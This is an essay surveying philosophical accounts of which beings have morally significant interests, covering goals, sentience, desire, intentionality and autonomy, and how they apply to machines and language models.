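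If every function has a beneficiary, we can ask who it is. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air. Carrying people is its function because people want to travel, so people are the beneficiaries. But a wild tree's roots have the function of absorbing water whether or not the tree is useful to anyone. Moosavi infers that an organism must itself be the beneficiary of at least some of its functions.

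Her proposal also deals with synthetic organisms and farm animals. People bred Merino sheep to grow wool for human use, but a sheep's heart and legs have functions that don't depend on that purpose, so the sheep also has a good of its own.

This excludes the thermostat, but only by using a different notion of a goal. Moosavi says that if an artefact came into existence by chance, with nobody to use it, we would have no basis for ascribing any ends to it. On Nagel's definition, such an artefact could still have a goal. Moosavi's argument needs her own notion, because on Nagel's a system can have a goal without anyone benefiting. But to say what a tree's roots are for in her sense, we must already assume that the tree can benefit.

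Moosavi denies that this makes the argument circular, because philosophers can defend the value-based account of functions for reasons unrelated to the moral status of trees. That is fair, and she limits her claim to what we are committed to if we ascribe functions in her sense. Her argument can't independently establish which things have interests. But a sentientist could decline the commitment by saying that roots absorb water, and that trees have roots because roots absorbed water in the past, without adding that this is good for anyone.

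### Accepting that machines have interests

Basl accepts the comparison with machines that Moosavi tries to avoid. He distinguishes "psychological interests", which depend on a mind, from "teleo interests", which a thing has because it is organised towards certain ends. He claims that if organisms that cannot feel have teleo interests, then so do machines that cannot feel, but he does not say that either has them.

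He then argues that even if machines have these interests, we can ignore them in practice. We mostly use machines for what their makers intended, so our purposes and theirs seldom conflict. When they do, he says, legitimate psychological interests always take precedence. For example, someone who doesn't want children is free to have an operation that stops healthy organs from doing their job. He also thinks biologists would be permitted to grow and then destroy a million trees if they could learn something important about the origins of plant life that way, with no harmful side effects.

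The tree example does not quite show that psychological interests always outweigh non-psychological ones. If interests add up and the experiment is permissible, each tree's interest counts for at most about a millionth of our interest in the result. That is still more than zero, so ten billion trees might outweigh what we would learn. To rule this out, Basl would have to say that no number of trees would be enough. He admits that someone might reject his verdict even about a million trees, and that he has no thought experiment that would persuade such a person without begging the question.

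He also allows for cases where no legitimate psychological interest is at stake, such as destroying a million trees for no good reason. He says this would be wrong on many other grounds, so we don't need to settle whether the trees' own interests add anything. His advice about machines is that "you may recycle your computers with impunity."

According to Moosavi, Basl went further in his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, arguing that teleo interests are generally not morally significant in plants or machines, so biocentrists are wrong. In one of his examples, the last woman on Earth is free to destroy her remaining artefacts. Moosavi replies that this may be because the artefacts have no interests. Her explanation seems simpler, since it is hard to see what we gain by calling something an interest if it never gives anyone a reason to do anything.

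### Feeling

If having a goal is not enough, an example from the philosopher Warren Quinn helps to show what is missing. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) describes Quinn's man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. He does not enjoy doing this or think any good will come of it. We can add that he climbs through windows and picks locks to reach the radios, so his behavior is both plastic and persistent.

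Quinn asked what makes an action sensible, but we can also ask whether turning on a radio does the man any good. It does not seem to, because the radios don't matter to him, even though he has a mind.

Sentientists think that things can matter only to a being that feels. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) states their view as the principle that all and only sentient beings have interests worthy of moral consideration. In the broad version of this principle, any kind of felt experience is enough, while the narrow version requires the capacity for pleasure and pain.

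One of Basl's examples favours the narrow version. He imagines a consciousness that experiences colours but has no emotional or other response to them. Showing it a red square and then leaving it in darkness would not harm it. Basl thinks the sensation we call pain would likewise not harm a being that was incapable of minding it.

Godfrey-Smith discusses two philosophers whose accounts combine feeling with having goals. Christine Korsgaard starts from the fact that agents choose what is good for them, and Martha Nussbaum starts from the injustice of wrongly blocking an animal's "significant striving". Both then restrict their conclusions to sentient animals. Godfrey-Smith asks why they need the restriction, and whether they could make a better case using agency alone. If striving is what matters, a plant's striving might matter too.

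One possible answer is that we owe an animal something only if it can feel, and that what it strives to do might help determine what we owe it. A bird in a comfortable cage may not be in pain, but the cage still prevents it from doing much of what it would otherwise try to do. On this view, the bird's moral standing doesn't come from its towardness, but we need to know what it strives to do in order to treat it well.

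Sentience adds consciousness to towardness, but it does not by definition add aboutness. A vague feeling of gloom, for example, might not be about anything. Nye and Yoldas argue that feelings do have intentionality. An itch or a pain seems to represent a disturbance in the body, and can do so mistakenly, as when someone feels pain in a limb they have lost. They suggest that much of the rest of the feeling is an urge to do something, such as scratch.

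### Desire without consciousness

Some philosophers think that a being without consciousness could have interests if it had desires. According to the desire-fulfilment theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Many of her desires have no effect on her experience most of the time. On an influential view, a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce behaviour likely to bring about what the agent wants. Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford infer that something could benefit from getting what it wants even if it had never been conscious.

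In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) points out that this reasoning may imply that too many things have interests that count. He writes that "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung," even though corporations also seem to have beliefs and aims in this sense.

Mogensen replies by separating two kinds of desire. In the behavioural sense, people want whatever they are motivated to bring about. In the attitudinal sense, they want something only if the prospect appeals to them. Suppose you would love the last slice of pizza but politely leave it for someone else. You did what you wanted in the behavioural sense, but you still seem to have made a small sacrifice. Mogensen therefore argues that fulfilling a desire is good for the person who has it only if the desire is attitudinal. He thinks attitudinal desires involve a positive emotion or similar state directed at what the person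 wants, or at least a disposition to have one.

The man with the radios has a behavioural desire but not an attitudinal one. At most, the thermostat has something like a behavioural desire.

Mogensen thinks emotions may not have to be feelings, though they seem to be, so this may not bring consciousness back in. Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty people poured and drank, but not how people said they felt. This is some evidence of an emotional reaction without a conscious feeling, though critics suggest that people had feelings too slight or brief to report.

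Even if unconscious emotions exist, they might not matter morally. Mogensen considers Kagan's story of a scientist on another planet who captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. Kagan stipulates that none of these robots is conscious, but thinks it would obviously be wrong to cut the robot open. He concludes that agency is enough for moral standing. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but he attributes our reaction to the robots' emotions, because breaking up a corporation, which is also an agent, doesn't trouble us in the same way.

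He gives the story only limited weight, because it is hard to imagine a desperate mother without imagining that she feels desperate. So he has only modest confidence that unconscious emotions could give a being interests. He is much more confident that satisfying a desire benefits a being only if the desire involves something like a positive emotion.

According to many theories, emotions involve monitoring the state of one's body. If these theories are right, a language model, which has no body, may be unable to want anything in the attitudinal sense even if it is conscious. Mogensen worries that such theories may describe only how emotions work in animals.

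### Representations that can be put to many uses

Nye and Yoldas treat aboutness as a direct requirement for having interests that count. They argue that on any plausible theory of welfare, only a being with mental states can be harmed in the morally important sense. Mental states, they add, need intentionality (aboutness) of their own, which the numbers on a dial lack. On their view, only a "true intentional system" has such intentionality, and its representations and goals must be able to combine with many others to produce different kinds of behaviour.

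A chess program fails the test, even though Dennett's intentional stance works well on it. When we say it wants to capture a piece, the words "capture" and "piece" describe our interest in the game. A person who understands what a piece is can also pack it in a box or look for it under the sofa. The program does nothing outside the game that would give its states such definite content.

Nye and Yoldas explain content using J. T. Whyte's theory of success semantics. Suppose Mary is in a state that represents that there is a desk in her room. According to the theory, the state represents this because it would combine with her goals to cause actions that would achieve those goals if there were a desk in her room. For example, if she wants exactly one desk, the state will lead her to turn down a friend's offer of another.

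This explains representations by goals, and most goals have to be explained by representations in turn. Whyte avoids a circle by starting with basic goals, which he defines without mentioning representations. A state is a basic goal for an outcome if the outcome does two things:

- It makes the state stop influencing behaviour.
- It makes the system more likely to repeat whatever led to the outcome when the state returns.

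Someone who craves cherries stops craving them when she tastes some, and is more likely to go back to the same bowl next time. A blow to the stomach might also end the craving, but it would not lead her to seek another.

Our thermostat meets half of this definition. Reaching 20 degrees stops the heating, but the device does not become more likely to repeat what worked. A system that learns from rewards, like Butlin's player with the key, comes closer. But if it learns only within one small game, it still lacks the required flexibility.

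The account is useful here because it builds aboutness out of something close to towardness. But Nye and Yoldas present it as a necessary condition for moral consideration, and do not show that everything that meets it can be harmed. The man with the radios may be a counterexample to that stronger claim, since he knows about doors, locks and radios and could use that knowledge for many other purposes.

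They think that all vertebrates qualify as true intentional systems, along with octopuses, bees, spiders and some other invertebrates. In 2021 they thought it extremely unlikely that any AI system qualified, because existing systems handled only a narrow range of tasks. Language models now handle a much wider range, so that reason is much weaker.

### Reasoning and planning

All these proposals assume that a being matters morally only if it can be better or worse off. Mogensen argues in his 2025 paper that this assumption may be mistaken. He imagines an agent called Artemis, who thinks about what she has reason to do, forms fairly accurate judgements about it, and acts on them. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. But she has no emotions, pleasures or pains, and he argues that this means nothing can be good or bad for her.

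Artemis might still be wronged if someone interfered with her choices. If your housemate is a vegan for moral reasons and you secretly add meat to her stew because you think she needs the protein, you wrong her even if the meat does her good. If our reasons to respect someone's choices don't depend on her welfare, they could apply to Artemis too.

Mogensen also uses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, who have conscious experiences and serious intellectual and moral aims but no emotions. It seems monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a berry. This is a reason to think that rational choice can matter without any capacity for happiness or suffering.

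Mogensen thinks our duty to help people depends largely on their welfare. Someone who asks for money for food has a claim on us that she would lack if she wanted the money for her church, even if the church mattered more to her. So we should perhaps leave Artemis free to pursue her goals, but we would have much less reason to help her reach them than we have to help one another.

Mogensen leaves open whether Artemis would have to be conscious. If she learns about the world by perception, her beliefs may be justified only by how things consciously appear to her. Alternatively, an agent might be autonomous without being conscious, but its autonomy might then give us no reason to respect it. He worries that this second view would be a kind of prejudice against the unconscious.

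In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) consider a similar threshold, robust agency, which they associate with certain forms of planning, reasoning or selecting actions. They argue that there is a realistic possibility both that robust agency is enough for moral consideration and that some AI systems will have it by around 2035. They treat consciousness as a separate basis for moral consideration.

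The word "robust" matters because a thermostat selects between two actions, so a broad sense of choosing actions would include it. Long and colleagues also warn that errors in either direction could do great harm. We might mistreat systems that matter, or make sacrifices for systems that do not. Giving moral weight to everything with a goal in the generalised sense would be the second mistake on an enormous scale.

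The table shows what each proposal adds to towardness. Some of the answers are inferences.

| Threshold | Does it add aboutness? | Does it add consciousness? | What else does it add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (the principle Godfrey-Smith discusses) | Not by definition | Yes | Pleasure and pain, on the narrow version |
| Attitudinal desire (Mogensen) | Yes, since the emotion has an object | Perhaps not | Emotion or something like it |
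| True intentional system (Nye and Yoldas) | Yes | Not by definition | Representations and goals that combine flexibly |
| Autonomy (Mogensen) | Yes | Left open | Rational reflection and judgements about what to do |
| Robust agency (Long and colleagues) | Probably, since planning involves representing outcomes | Not by definition | Certain forms of planning, reasoning or selecting actions |

### Goals as evidence of feeling

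How an animal pursues its goals may help us find out whether it can feel, even if having a goal does not by itself give it interests. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment on bumblebees that Matilda Gibbons and colleagues published in 2022. The bees avoided unpleasantly hot feeders, but less so when those feeders gave sweeter sugar water than the cool ones. They relied on their memory of the feeders, so they were not just flinching from the heat.

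The bees seem to have weighed two goals against each other, which is more than a reflex could do. Godfrey-Smith considers this good, though not decisive, evidence that they feel pain.

Other evidence concerns an animal's general condition. After an electric shock, snails become more sensitive to many kinds of stimulus, not only shocks. Mogensen describes similar work on fruit flies. When a shadow passes over them repeatedly, as a predator's might, they stay agitated for tens of seconds after it has gone. Diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people, makes the flies more willing to explore open spaces they normally avoid. On Mogensen's view, such states might matter morally even if flies are not conscious.

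An engineer could build a robot that made the same trade-off as the bees by subtracting a number for heat from a number for sweetness, but we would have much less reason to think it felt anything. As Basl points out, when we judge whether an animal has experiences, we can also consider its shared ancestry with us and the similarities between its body and ours. A robot has neither, so we have to interpret its behaviour without that evidence.
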